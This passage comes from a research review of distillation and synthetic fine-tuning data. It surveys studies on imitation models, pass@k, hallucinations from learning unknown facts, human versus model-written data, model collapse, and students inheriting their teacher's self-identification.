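The drop from 20 to 15 is weak evidence that the student lost any knowledge. An answer counts only if it exactly matches the reference, so a student that has learned to reply in chatty paragraphs can give the right answer and still fail. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect that the conversational data conflicts with the tests. The rise to 27 is probably also due to answer format, since the targeted pairs taught the student to answer in a few words. Those pairs can't have contained many of the facts in the test, so the student must have already learned most of them.

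That supports the premise about pretraining but fits less well with the paper's main advice to build better base models instead of collecting more imitation data. On this test, the 7B student with targeted data scored 22, two points more than the untrained 13B model.

### Whether raters were fooled

One of the paper's examples shows how a rater could miss a student's error. Asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, ChatGPT and the student both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary. In its list, the student wrote that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, but REINFORCE has no critic. A rater who doesn't know the subject would have little reason to prefer ChatGPT's answer.

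Gudibande and colleagues did not have experts mark the 255 pairs of answers. The ratings and the benchmarks used different questions, and the raters' questions may have been easier. The team also left out prompts about code, which crowd workers can't reliably judge, and that would have hidden one of the students' weaknesses. So the experiment shows that ratings and benchmarks can disagree, but not how often the raters misjudged the answers they saw.

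In a later experiment, fine-tuning also made the student's answers more appealing but did not make it better informed. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 15,000 Alpaca examples. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 38.8% to 50.5%, while its accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. A language model judged the AlpacaEval answers, and the researchers took the two measurements at different points in training.

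### Facts and procedures

The premise that fine-tuning adds almost nothing has held up less well. DeepSeek's student models beat far larger models on competition maths after training on reasoning traces. A program marked their answers, so a confident tone could not have raised their scores.

The amount of data explains part of the difference from 2023. DeepSeek used almost 30 times as many tokens as Gudibande and colleagues. But s1 needed only 1,000 traces, so the content must matter too. ChatGPT's answers mostly gave conclusions, while the traces show how to reach them. The newer base models were also much better at maths. Gudibande and colleagues limited their claim to the methods of the time and expected better base models and far larger datasets to narrow the gap.

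A student can benefit widely from a few examples of a procedure, such as checking a result by substituting it back into the equation, because the procedure works on many problems. A fact such as a minor politician's birthplace helps with hardly any question except the one about that birthplace.

Copying a procedure can also change both style and ability. A student that writes "Wait, let me check" has copied a stylistic habit, but if it then finds its mistake, it has also become better at maths. The habit doesn't help on every task. According to *ReJump* (2025), distilled models explore and verify more than their base models, but they also overthink and lose track more. They can therefore do worse on MATH-500 while doing better on Game of 24, a number puzzle that rewards trying many combinations.

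### Counting problems solved in many tries

A higher score could mean that the student solves new problems, or that it more reliably solves ones the base model sometimes solved already. Researchers try to distinguish these with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

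Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers sample $n$ attempts, with $n \geq k$, and count the $c$ correct ones. They then compute the chance that $k$ of these attempts, picked at random, include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose a model gets 2 out of 256 attempts right on a problem. Its pass@1 is 0.8%, but its pass@128 is 75%. If training only makes such rare successes more common, the student should lead at small $k$ and the base model should catch up at large $k$. The student should stay ahead at large $k$ if training lets it solve problems that the base model can't.

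Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that, given enough attempts at each problem, base models usually caught up with versions of themselves trained by reinforcement learning. In one run, Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on the training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. But DeepSeek's distilled 7B student stayed clearly ahead of its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts $k$ they tried. They compared only one such pair of models, and they report the result only as a curve.

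Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with DeepSeek's 1.5B student in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*. With 256 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, the student solved 21 problems (70.0%) at least once and its base model solved 17 (56.7%). Doubling the base model's attempts to 512 did not increase its total.

Some of these successes may be luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the correct one 23% of the time. To check, Yue and colleagues read the correct attempts at the hardest AIME 2024 problems, and found sound reasoning from the base model on five of the six problems they could judge. They also checked the version trained by reinforcement learning, but not the distilled student.

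Kim and colleagues also tried to find out what the teacher had added. They sampled 256 attempts from the base model at each of 7,500 competition problems and dropped every problem it never solved. They then trained it on up to four correct QwQ-32B solutions to each remaining problem. They reasoned that these solutions could teach better ways of working but no new knowledge. The student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the base model matched it when both had many attempts at each problem (large $k$). Of 18 problems that the base model had solved in one to four of its 256 attempts, this student never solved seven, while DeepSeek's student failed on only two of the 18.

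Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it brings new knowledge. However, their experiment doesn't separate the effect of new knowledge from other differences in training. DeepSeek's student had a different teacher and 800,000 samples, while theirs had at most 30,000, all on problems the base model could already solve. Harder problems or more practice might explain the result equally well. They also don't identify any fact that DeepSeek's student had learned and the base model hadn't.

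### New ability or ability drawn out

Even a lead at large $k$ doesn't settle whether an ability is new. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so in a strict sense the base model could already write any solution. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore propose a practical boundary called accessible support, which covers what a model can produce within a realistic budget of attempts and computation. Training draws out an ability if it makes something inside this boundary more likely, and creates one if it moves the boundary.

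Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of writing a certain solution. It has a 92% chance of finding the solution within 256 attempts, so training that makes the model reliable only draws out an ability it already had. Now suppose another solution needs five unusual steps in a row, each with a 1% chance. The base model can take each step, but its chance of taking all five is one in ten billion, so it will practically never succeed. If a student learns to solve this problem from a teacher's text, that is a new ability by Li and Liu's definition, though someone else might say that the student only learned to combine steps it already had.

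Prefix recovery, described in the previous section, could help distinguish these cases. If the base model can usually finish a solution once it has the teacher's opening steps, training may mainly have taught it how to begin. If it still fails when given most of the solution, it probably lacks something more basic.

Better prompting is another test because it doesn't change the model's weights. *NeuReasoner* (2026) uses structured prompts to guide a model through each step of a problem. In several domains, the guided models matched or outperformed the same kind of models with trained reasoning modes. That training can't have been necessary for the abilities these prompts brought out. The prompts worked less well on tasks involving risk and uncertainty.

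The extra reach doesn't have to come from a large teacher either. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) trained models on reworked expert solutions, and their pass@128 was similar to that of models distilled from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. The content of the solutions may therefore matter more than which model wrote them.

### Training on facts the student does not know

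Gudibande and colleagues also warned that imitating a better model could teach a student to make up facts. Suppose the teacher answers "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County". A student that has already learned this fact is trained to report it, but one that hasn't can lower its loss only by producing a specific place name without any basis, and it may learn to do the same for other questions. A stronger teacher makes this more likely, because more of the facts in its answers will be new to the student.

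Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using Google's now-outdated PaLM 2-S. To measure how reliably the model could already answer each question, they prompted it with ten different sets of worked examples, each time taking its most probable answer and 16 random samples. They then fine-tuned it on equal-sized sets of facts, grouped by how reliably it had answered, and tested it on other facts.

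| How the model answered the training facts beforehand | All test questions, best point | All test questions, after 50 passes | Well-known facts, best point | Well-known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Most probable answer sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Only random samples sometimes right | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
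| Never right | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After long training on unknown facts, the model got almost half of the well-known facts wrong. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, so most of the damage came late. When training stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes, removing the unknown facts from a mixed set made almost no difference. Developers who make only two or three passes through their data may therefore see little of this harm.

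Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" raised the model's accuracy on the questions it answered from 43.0% to 61.8%, and longer training did not reduce that accuracy. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all the questions right, a smaller share than before.

### Guessing or forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues, including Gekhman, later found the same damage in newer Qwen and Llama models but explained it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew rose to 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the new ones. When they trained it only on known facts, its accuracy stayed near 96%. They argue that new facts overwrite similar old ones.

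To test this, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If training on unknown facts simply teaches a model to guess, both kinds should lower its accuracy on real places equally. After training on a million invented facts, that accuracy fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. With 10,000 facts, the drop grew steadily as the names became more like real ones.

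They also prevented most of the damage. They trained the model briefly on known facts and froze a copy. Then, while the model learned the new facts, they penalised it when its probabilities moved away from the copy's. Accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without the penalty.

This is good evidence that interference causes most of the forgetting, but it doesn't rule out guessing. A model could learn to guess about anything that looks like a place name and treat codes as a separate case. Kaplan and colleagues also counted only errors on questions the model had previously answered correctly, while guessing matters most for questions it could never answer.

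*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) measured something closer to guessing. The researchers split the answers in a human-written instruction dataset into separate claims and questioned the base model, Qwen3-4B, about each one. They then made three versions of the dataset with the same prompts, the same 1,777 answers to rewrite and the same 302 refusals. The versions were meant to differ only in the share of factual claims that the base model already knew. The table shows the results of asking the trained models for biographies of 500 people.

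| Known claims in training | Refusals | Correct claims | Share of claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models saw the same number of refusals in training, but only the one trained on known claims refused often. When the other training answers contain facts the model hasn't already learned, training doesn't teach it to refuse when it lacks knowledge. The figures imply that the model trained on known claims made about 2,500 false claims, compared with about 5,700 for the model trained on unknown ones. The model trained on known claims also gave fewer correct facts. Raising the share of known claims from none to half made little difference, so a modest share of unknown claims may be enough to cause the problem. Becker and colleagues did not control the length of the answers, which differed somewhat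 across the three versions.

An experiment in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also supports the guessing account. When fine-tuned models couldn't answer a question, they imitated the responses paired with unknown examples in their training data. A model can both forget old facts and learn to guess when it lacks the answer.

In Becker and colleagues' main comparison, having the student write its own training answers did no better at avoiding the problem than ordinary fine-tuning. The base model's answers also contained false claims, and training reinforced them.

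### What the two sides still dispute

Researchers who think fine-tuning mainly brings out existing abilities and those who think it can add new ones now agree that most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining, and that a small fine-tuning set is a poor way to add more. They also agree that a teacher's text can still make a student much better at solving problems. Gudibande and colleagues' advice not to imitate better models therefore makes more sense for facts than for procedures. For example, the accuracy of the medical student model described earlier rose while the facts in its explanations got worse.

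Researchers still disagree about how much fine-tuning contributes. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in 2023 with the 1,000-example LIMA dataset, fine-tuning mostly teaches a model which format to use. Gekhman and colleagues consider this too simple. Their best student was trained on facts that the model only sometimes got right before fine-tuning. It beat the one trained on facts the model always got right, although the format was the same.

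Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, address the dispute by measuring how much information someone has to add to a model to get a given score on a task. They look for the shortest program that gets that score using the model, and count any training data or new weights it needs as part of its length. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance.

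That seems to favour the hypothesis, but the results depend on the model. Models that had only been pretrained typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach the best scores, while models that had also been post-trained reached the same scores with far shorter programs. Post-training had made those abilities much easier to use, even if pretraining had supplied them. The measured lengths are upper limits, because shorter programs may exist that nobody has found. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't say how short a program must be for the change to count as superficial, because they see no principled way to choose a cutoff.

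## What is gained and lost against human-written data

People can contribute to a fine-tuning dataset by writing the prompts, by writing the answers, or by checking the examples and choosing which to keep. Most datasets that developers call synthetic still rely on people for at least one of these. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, sort public datasets by who wrote the prompts and who wrote the answers, and the same can be done for most of the datasets in the earlier sections:

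| Dataset | Prompts | Answers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | People | People | 15,011 |
| No Robots | People | People | 10,000 |
| LIMA | People | People | 1,000 |
| WildChat | People | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 529,428 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | People | 25 models | 1,000,000 |
| Instruction backtranslation | LLaMA | People | 41,821 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | 52,002 |
| Magpie (filtered) | Llama 70B | Llama 70B | 300,000 |

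WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M collect real conversations in which people wrote the prompts and chatbots wrote the replies. Even Alpaca's model-written data started from 175 human-written tasks. The way data is checked doesn't depend on who wrote it. Researchers chose LIMA's examples themselves, a model scored the pairs in instruction backtranslation, and DeepSeek used a program to check its reasoning traces.

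### The price of an example

A model's answers cost a few hundred times less than a person's. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, paid $0.0023 for each answer that GPT-4o wrote to a school maths problem, and they cite an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written example. They paid $0.0011 for GPT-4o to judge which of two answers was better, compared with a reported $0.67 for a person. Long traces cost more, but DeepSeek's estimate for its 800,000 samples is still just over a cent each.

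A human-written example can also be worth many synthetic ones. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, used eight datasets in which a model checks a claim or answers a question using a supplied passage. They had GPT-3.5 write new examples from the same kinds of passages, then replaced more and more of the human examples with these while keeping the total fixed. On almost all the datasets, the student did only slightly worse until 90% of the data was synthetic, and then much worse. In training sets of 5,000 examples, including 125 human ones reliably improved on purely synthetic data. The pattern held when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the synthetic examples.

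Ashok and May then estimated how many extra synthetic examples would help as much as 200 human ones. Their median estimates were 237 for FEVER, 6,006 for ROPES, 16,905 for WANLI and 36,901 for FairyTaleQA, which is about 1 to 185 synthetic examples per human one. At the prices above, a human example costs at least 217 times as much as a synthetic one, so synthetic data would be cheaper on all four datasets. But the estimates are very uncertain, and the mean for FairyTaleQA is 281,951. Ashok and May also suggest that some human data may allow scores that no amount of synthetic data can reach.

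### Prompts from real users

To test whether human prompts are better, Ma and colleagues took the opening messages of conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and had newer models answer them. They trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on these pairs and on Magpie data of the same size, using the same model to write the answers in both datasets. GPT-4 then scored the trained models from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations.

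| Model that wrote the answers | Examples | Human prompts | Magpie prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 6.20 | 5.61 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 6.50 | 5.82 |

Human prompts produced better students in both cases. Selection may explain some of this advantage, because Ma and colleagues kept only the highest-scored pairs from a pool of about 453,000. Replacing the answers made a much larger difference. The student scored at most 4.15 with the original answers, which various models had written in 2023, and 6.82 when Llama 3.1 405B answered the full set of prompts.

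Real users' prompts show what people ask about, and in what proportions. A model's guesses can get those proportions wrong, and the persona datasets described earlier were also less varied than human-written ones. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compares how people and language models answered a survey question about the data that drones collect. In the human group, 29.6% of answers mentioned wanting the data deleted, compared with 11.1% in the model group. The models' answers covered a median of four themes each, compared with one for the human answers, but were more similar in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.535 compared with 0.347. The study was about survey respondents secretly using language models, a problem that also affects anyone who pays for human-written training data.

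### Different answers to the same prompts

People's answers vary more in form than a model's, which seems to make them harder to learn from. *SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tested this with coding questions from Stack Exchange and general prompts from LIMA. Models either rewrote the human answers, keeping the content, or answered from scratch. GPT-4 rated the correctness of 100 answers of each kind. The coding score is the percentage of the student's programs that passed their tests, and the win rate is against GPT-4, with Llama 3 70B as the judge.

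| Who wrote the training answers | Correctness, coding | Student's coding score | Correctness, general | Student's win rate, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.70 | 26.6 | 4.14 | 1.93 |
| People, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 3.70 | 29.8 | 4.00 | 3.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.45 | 31.0 | 4.16 | 5.67 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.70 | 26.4 | 3.48 | 6.22 |

Rewriting the human coding answers did not make them more correct, but it accounted for about three quarters of the gain from using GPT-3.5. It also made their form more consistent, reducing the standard deviation of one vocabulary measure from 24.2 to 8.2. Consistency did not make up for bad content, since Llama 2 13B's much less accurate coding answers gave no improvement over human ones. On general prompts, Llama 2 13B's answers were also the least accurate, but they produced a higher win rate than GPT-3.5's. A program marked the code, while a language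 model judged the general answers.

These are old models, but newer experiments on reasoning also favour model-written answers. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked people with maths competition experience to write out their full thinking on 50 problems. Qwen2.5-32B trained on these solutions solved 5.5% of test problems. Training on three revised versions of the solutions, which added phrases such as "But wait..." and simpler special cases, gave between 3.9% and 5.0%. Training on QwQ-32B-Preview's traces for the same problems gave 19.3%.

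Du and colleagues noticed that people usually write up a solution after finding it, so they often state a conclusion before the steps that lead to it. A reasoning model's trace shows the steps in the order it took them. QwQ is also from the student's model family, so its text was probably easier for the student to learn. When another Qwen model edited the human solutions, the student's score rose to between 7.8% and 10.0%.

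More recently, *Third Eye* (Dutta, Padala and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on their own solutions to maths and coding problems, after a program had checked them. Using the datasets' reference solutions to the same problems instead lowered average accuracy by 11.56 points. After training on reference solutions, 18.6% of Llama's programs contained syntax errors, compared with 1.7% after training on its own. These results are weak evidence of how good human solutions are in general, because the reference solutions were only about half as long and each round of training repeated two examples hundreds of times.

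Human checking can also be tested separately. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), an AI agent searches for training data and a person decides what to keep. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 45.2 across five fields before training, 46.5 after training on data a person selected, and 46.9 after training on data from the best agent working alone. The person's choices raised the maths score from 65.3 to 72.5 but lowered the science score from 31.9 to 25.9.

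### LIMA and the longest Alpaca answers

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known argument for training on a small amount of careful human writing. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples: 400 from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for fiction, 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions and 200 they wrote themselves. Crowd workers compared the resulting model's answers with other models' on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time and text-davinci-003's 65% of the time. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of the same base model trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples.

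In smaller tests, Zhou and colleagues found that filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the student's score by half a point on a six-point scale. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples did not raise it. They concluded that quality and variety matter more than quantity.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, then got similar results with almost no effort. They simply took the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. With Llama 2 7B as the student and GPT-4 as the judge, this set won 46.3% of comparisons against LIMA and lost 28.3%. They also had GPT-3.5 criticise and rewrite the long answers. On two standard tests with three base models, the scores were:

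| Base model and test | LIMA | Longest Alpaca answers | Longest, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 2.74 | 3.16 | 6.00 |
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 6.76 | 7.13 | 11.74 |
| Llama 2 13B, AlpacaEval 2 | 5.64 | 4.80 | 8.44 |
| Llama 2 7B, MT-Bench | 3.95 | 3.96 | 4.18 |
| Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | 6.18 | 5.80 | 6.00 |
| Llama 2 13B, MT-Bench | 5.18 | 5.32 | 6.09 |

Students trained on the longest Alpaca answers did about as well overall as those trained on LIMA, and rewriting those answers usually helped much more than selecting them by length. Zhao and colleagues found evidence that the judges weren't just favoring long answers. On their own test prompts, the two groups of students wrote answers of similar length. When they forced a student trained on all of Alpaca to write longer answers, the judges still preferred the one trained on only the longest examples.

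The judges may instead be rewarding qualities that often come with length, such as detail and tidy structure. When GPT-3.5 rated the training examples, it gave most of the long ones only 3.5 out of 5. On tests of knowledge and reasoning that need no judge, training on LIMA raised the average score from 53.1% to 55.9%, while training on the longest Alpaca answers raised it by only about a point. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports a clearer failure by a judge on school maths problems. GPT-4o preferred the answers of a model trained on LIMA to those of one trained on 1,000 maths examples, even though many of the LIMA model's answers were wrong.

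People may have much the same preferences. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, almost as often as the workers agreed with each other (82%). Human raters did prefer the student trained on the longest answers to the one trained on all of Alpaca, in 71% of 425 judgements, but Zhao and colleagues did not ask them to compare the longest-answers student with LIMA. The tie between LIMA and the longest answers therefore shows that careful human writing had little advantage with these judges, but not that the two sets teach a model to be equally accurate.

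### How rare cases disappear

Human data may matter more when models train on each other's text for several generations. Researchers call the resulting decline "model collapse", and models often lose rare cases first.

Suppose that 5 of the 100 examples in a dataset are in Welsh. A model learns the proportions exactly and writes 100 new examples, the next model trains only on those, and so on. Each set has the same expected share of Welsh as the one before, but the actual number varies by chance. It might go from 5 to 3, then 4, 1 and 0. At 0 the loss is permanent, because no later model sees any Welsh. These are the chances that Welsh has disappeared:

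| Rounds of retraining | Starting with 5 Welsh examples in 100 | Starting with 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 2 | 4% | 53% |
| 6 | 25% | 76% |
| 10 | 41% | 84% |

A larger dataset helps only if it contains more Welsh examples, because a single example is about as likely to disappear from a dataset of a million as from one of a hundred. This calculation ignores the fact that real models generalise and make errors. Sampling at a low temperature makes rare examples disappear faster because it favours common text.

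The overall count for a category can hide the loss of its typical examples. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained image generators for six rounds on a mixture of real and generated pictures of clothing and accessories. Afterwards, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share, as other images drifted into the category and replaced them.

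### Replacing, adding and checking

Collapse depends heavily on whether new text replaces the old data or joins it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked this out for a simple linear model. If $E$ is the error after training on the original data, then in the simplest case the error after $n$ rounds is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = nE, \qquad E_{\text{add}} = E\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65E$$

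When each round replaces the data, the error grows without limit and reaches $10E$ after ten rounds. Adding to the data instead keeps the error to $1.55E$ after ten rounds, because each round's new text is a smaller share of the total and does less harm. Using more synthetic text each round without keeping the original slows the growth but doesn't stop it, and the error reaches about $2.9E$ after ten rounds.

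Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. Loss on held-out text rose each time they replaced the earlier data with model output, but stayed level or fell when they kept all the earlier data. The "real" data in this experiment was a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. So keeping the original data can prevent collapse into something worse than that data, whether people or models wrote it. With images of faces, the error rose slowly even when the researchers kept all the data.

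Adding data is a limited remedy. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that it works only under certain mathematical conditions. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that the final model can still be worse than one trained on real data alone. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), adding a little fresh human data in each round may not be enough either. In the Welsh example, if 2 of every 100 examples came fresh from the original source, Welsh would have only about a one in ten chance of returning in each round after it disappeared. If half did, its expected share would recover to 2.5% in the next round and 3.75% in the one after.

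*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) takes the more pessimistic view that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. This disagreement is partly about definitions. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only error that grows without limit as collapse, while other researchers include any steady decline.

Checking the synthetic text can also prevent collapse, but a biased checker can make it worse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) shows that a checker with a narrow set of reference examples removes the variety that later rounds need. If a checker rejected half of the Welsh examples in each round because they looked unusual, and accepted everything else, their share would fall from 5% to less than 0.1% in six rounds, even if none were lost by chance.

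A good checker doesn't guarantee steady improvement either. Dutta and colleagues trained five models twice on their own checked solutions. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.3 points above the original model after the first update and 3.2 points below it after the second, while SmolLM3-3B fell by 3.4 points and then by another 4.3. For Qwen3-8B, the effect of the second update was unclear. These declines are different from the loss of rare cases over many generations, and training on only two examples at a time may have caused much of them.

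Ordinary distillation is a single step from teacher to student, so it doesn't cause collapse by itself. The risk is greater for pretraining on web text, where developers often can't tell which pages a model wrote. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the usual remedies assume a developer controls the training loop, knows which model wrote the text, or has labels for it.

### Whether the teacher sets an upper limit

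A student that learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would be exactly as accurate as the teacher. This is the basis for the common claim that a student can't exceed its teacher. But developers can change what the student learns by selecting from the teacher's text. If $q(y \mid x)$ is the teacher's probability of writing answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $V(x,y)$ is 1 when a checker accepts the answer and 0 when it doesn't, the student learns

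$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\,V(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} q(y' \mid x)\,V(x,y')}$$

A teacher that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts has a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If a perfect checker removes the wrong answers, the student trains only on correct ones and can learn to solve such problems far more reliably than the teacher. Du and colleagues built their training set this way, sampling 512 solutions to each problem and keeping a correct one. In Ho and colleagues' experiment, the student that beat its teacher on date questions had also trained only on explanations with correct answers.

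A checker helps less if it makes mistakes. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, then 87% of the accepted answers are right. If the checker accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the figure stays at 60%. Selection also produces no examples for problems the teacher never solves, although the student may still learn something useful from other problems. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a checked subset of synthetic data worked much better than training on unchecked data, and sometimes better than training on the full human-written dataset.

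Without a checker, a developer can use the teacher's most common answer. The student that Du and colleagues trained on QwQ's traces was right in 19.3% of single attempts, but its most common answer out of 64 was right for 33.6% of problems. A new model trained only on those most common answers could learn to give them on the first attempt. This works only when the teacher's mistakes are scattered, because if it makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, the student learns that mistake.

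Several teachers can also produce a student that is better overall than any one of them. If one teacher scores 90% in maths and 50% in law, and another the reverse, each averages 70%. A student that learned maths from the first and law from the second could approach 90% in both. The specialist teachers described earlier are based on this idea, and developers still use it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes separate teachers for agentic tasks and for alignment. The developers fine-tuned both teachers on many of the same examples and found that this made it faster to distil them into one student later.

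All these methods work best when someone can tell which answers are right, or at least which teacher is better at which tasks. For advice or creative writing, the judge is usually another language model, with the same weaknesses as the judges that preferred wrong answers in maths. A student trained on text selected by such a judge can score higher than its teacher without being more accurate.

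## Traits the student inherits without being taught them

Developers usually want a student to learn its teacher's abilities, but the teacher's text can also pass on traits they did not want. The most visible is the teacher's name. The survey *Some models don't identify with their official name* tested 102 models in English and Chinese with questions such as "Who are you?" Either 36 or 38 of them (the survey gives both figures) named a different model at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77% of its responses and Kimi K2.5 in 39%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only in Chinese, where it called itself ChatGPT in one answer and DeepSeek's model in another.

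### Why a student gives the wrong name

If a training answer reads "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic", training on it makes the student more likely to produce those words when asked about its identity. The loss doesn't distinguish whether "I" refers to the teacher or the student. Lambert says this kind of training teaches clusters of tokens, which then keep appearing in the student's output, and that this is why some Chinese models say they are Claude.

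Very little data is enough to teach such phrases. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) measured the probability of a disclaimer beginning "As an AI language model, I don't have". The probability was still near zero after four trillion tokens of pretraining, but fine-tuning on 0.65 billion tokens multiplied it by about 200.

A student can also pick up the name when the data never mention it. The experiment in *model self identification could be subliminally transferred* used 1,000 everyday questions from No Robots, with answers from people or from various models. A filter removed every example that mentioned AI, a model or a company that makes one. These are the results for the base model OLMo-3-32B, which already gave various names before training:

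| Who wrote the answers | Calls itself GPT | Calls itself Claude |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 25.6% | 4.0% |
| People | 45.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Not reported | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not reported | 54.0% |

The likely explanation is that the base model had seen a lot of chatbot text in pretraining and learned which names go with which style. OLMo 3's pretraining data mention ChatGPT 62.8 million times. To test this explanation, the experimenters had another model rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" English, such as "Brazil have many cities". This removed nearly all the effect in two of three instruction-tuned students, but the third kept 28 of its 66 points. Each result comes from one training run and 22 questions, so only the large differences are informative.

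If a model identifies itself by another model's name, that is weak evidence that its developer trained it on the other model's output. The developer may have collected that output by accident with ordinary web pages, as DeepSeek says it did. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves, and attributed this to hallucination because their outputs were otherwise unlike those of the models they named. These differences make it unlikely that the models were renamed copies, but a student trained partly on another model's answers could also write differently from it.

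Developers filter out such text because it makes the student say false things about itself. According to *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025), about 15% of GPT-4's answers in one dataset contained phrases such as "a language model" or "my knowledge update". In one answer, GPT-4 declined to describe recent events at Marina Bay because its knowledge ended in early 2023. A student trained on that answer may learn the wrong cutoff date and learn to decline questions it could have answered. The researchers found such answers by matching phrases and edited them by hand.

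*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) also lists "identity leaks" among the things its developers removed. The *Olmo 3* (2025) report describes removing mentions of knowledge cutoffs and of other models' names. Each filtering stage removed at most 1% of most datasets, but the report says that preserving a model's identity also requires a carefully designed system prompt. A model that doesn't confuse itself with other companies' models may still not know its own version. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, found that without a system prompt, the newest Claude and OpenAI models named their family correctly but not their version.

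### Preferences carried by lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher can pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Removing names and telltale phrases may not prevent this, because it relies on a reader being able to recognise the unwanted text.

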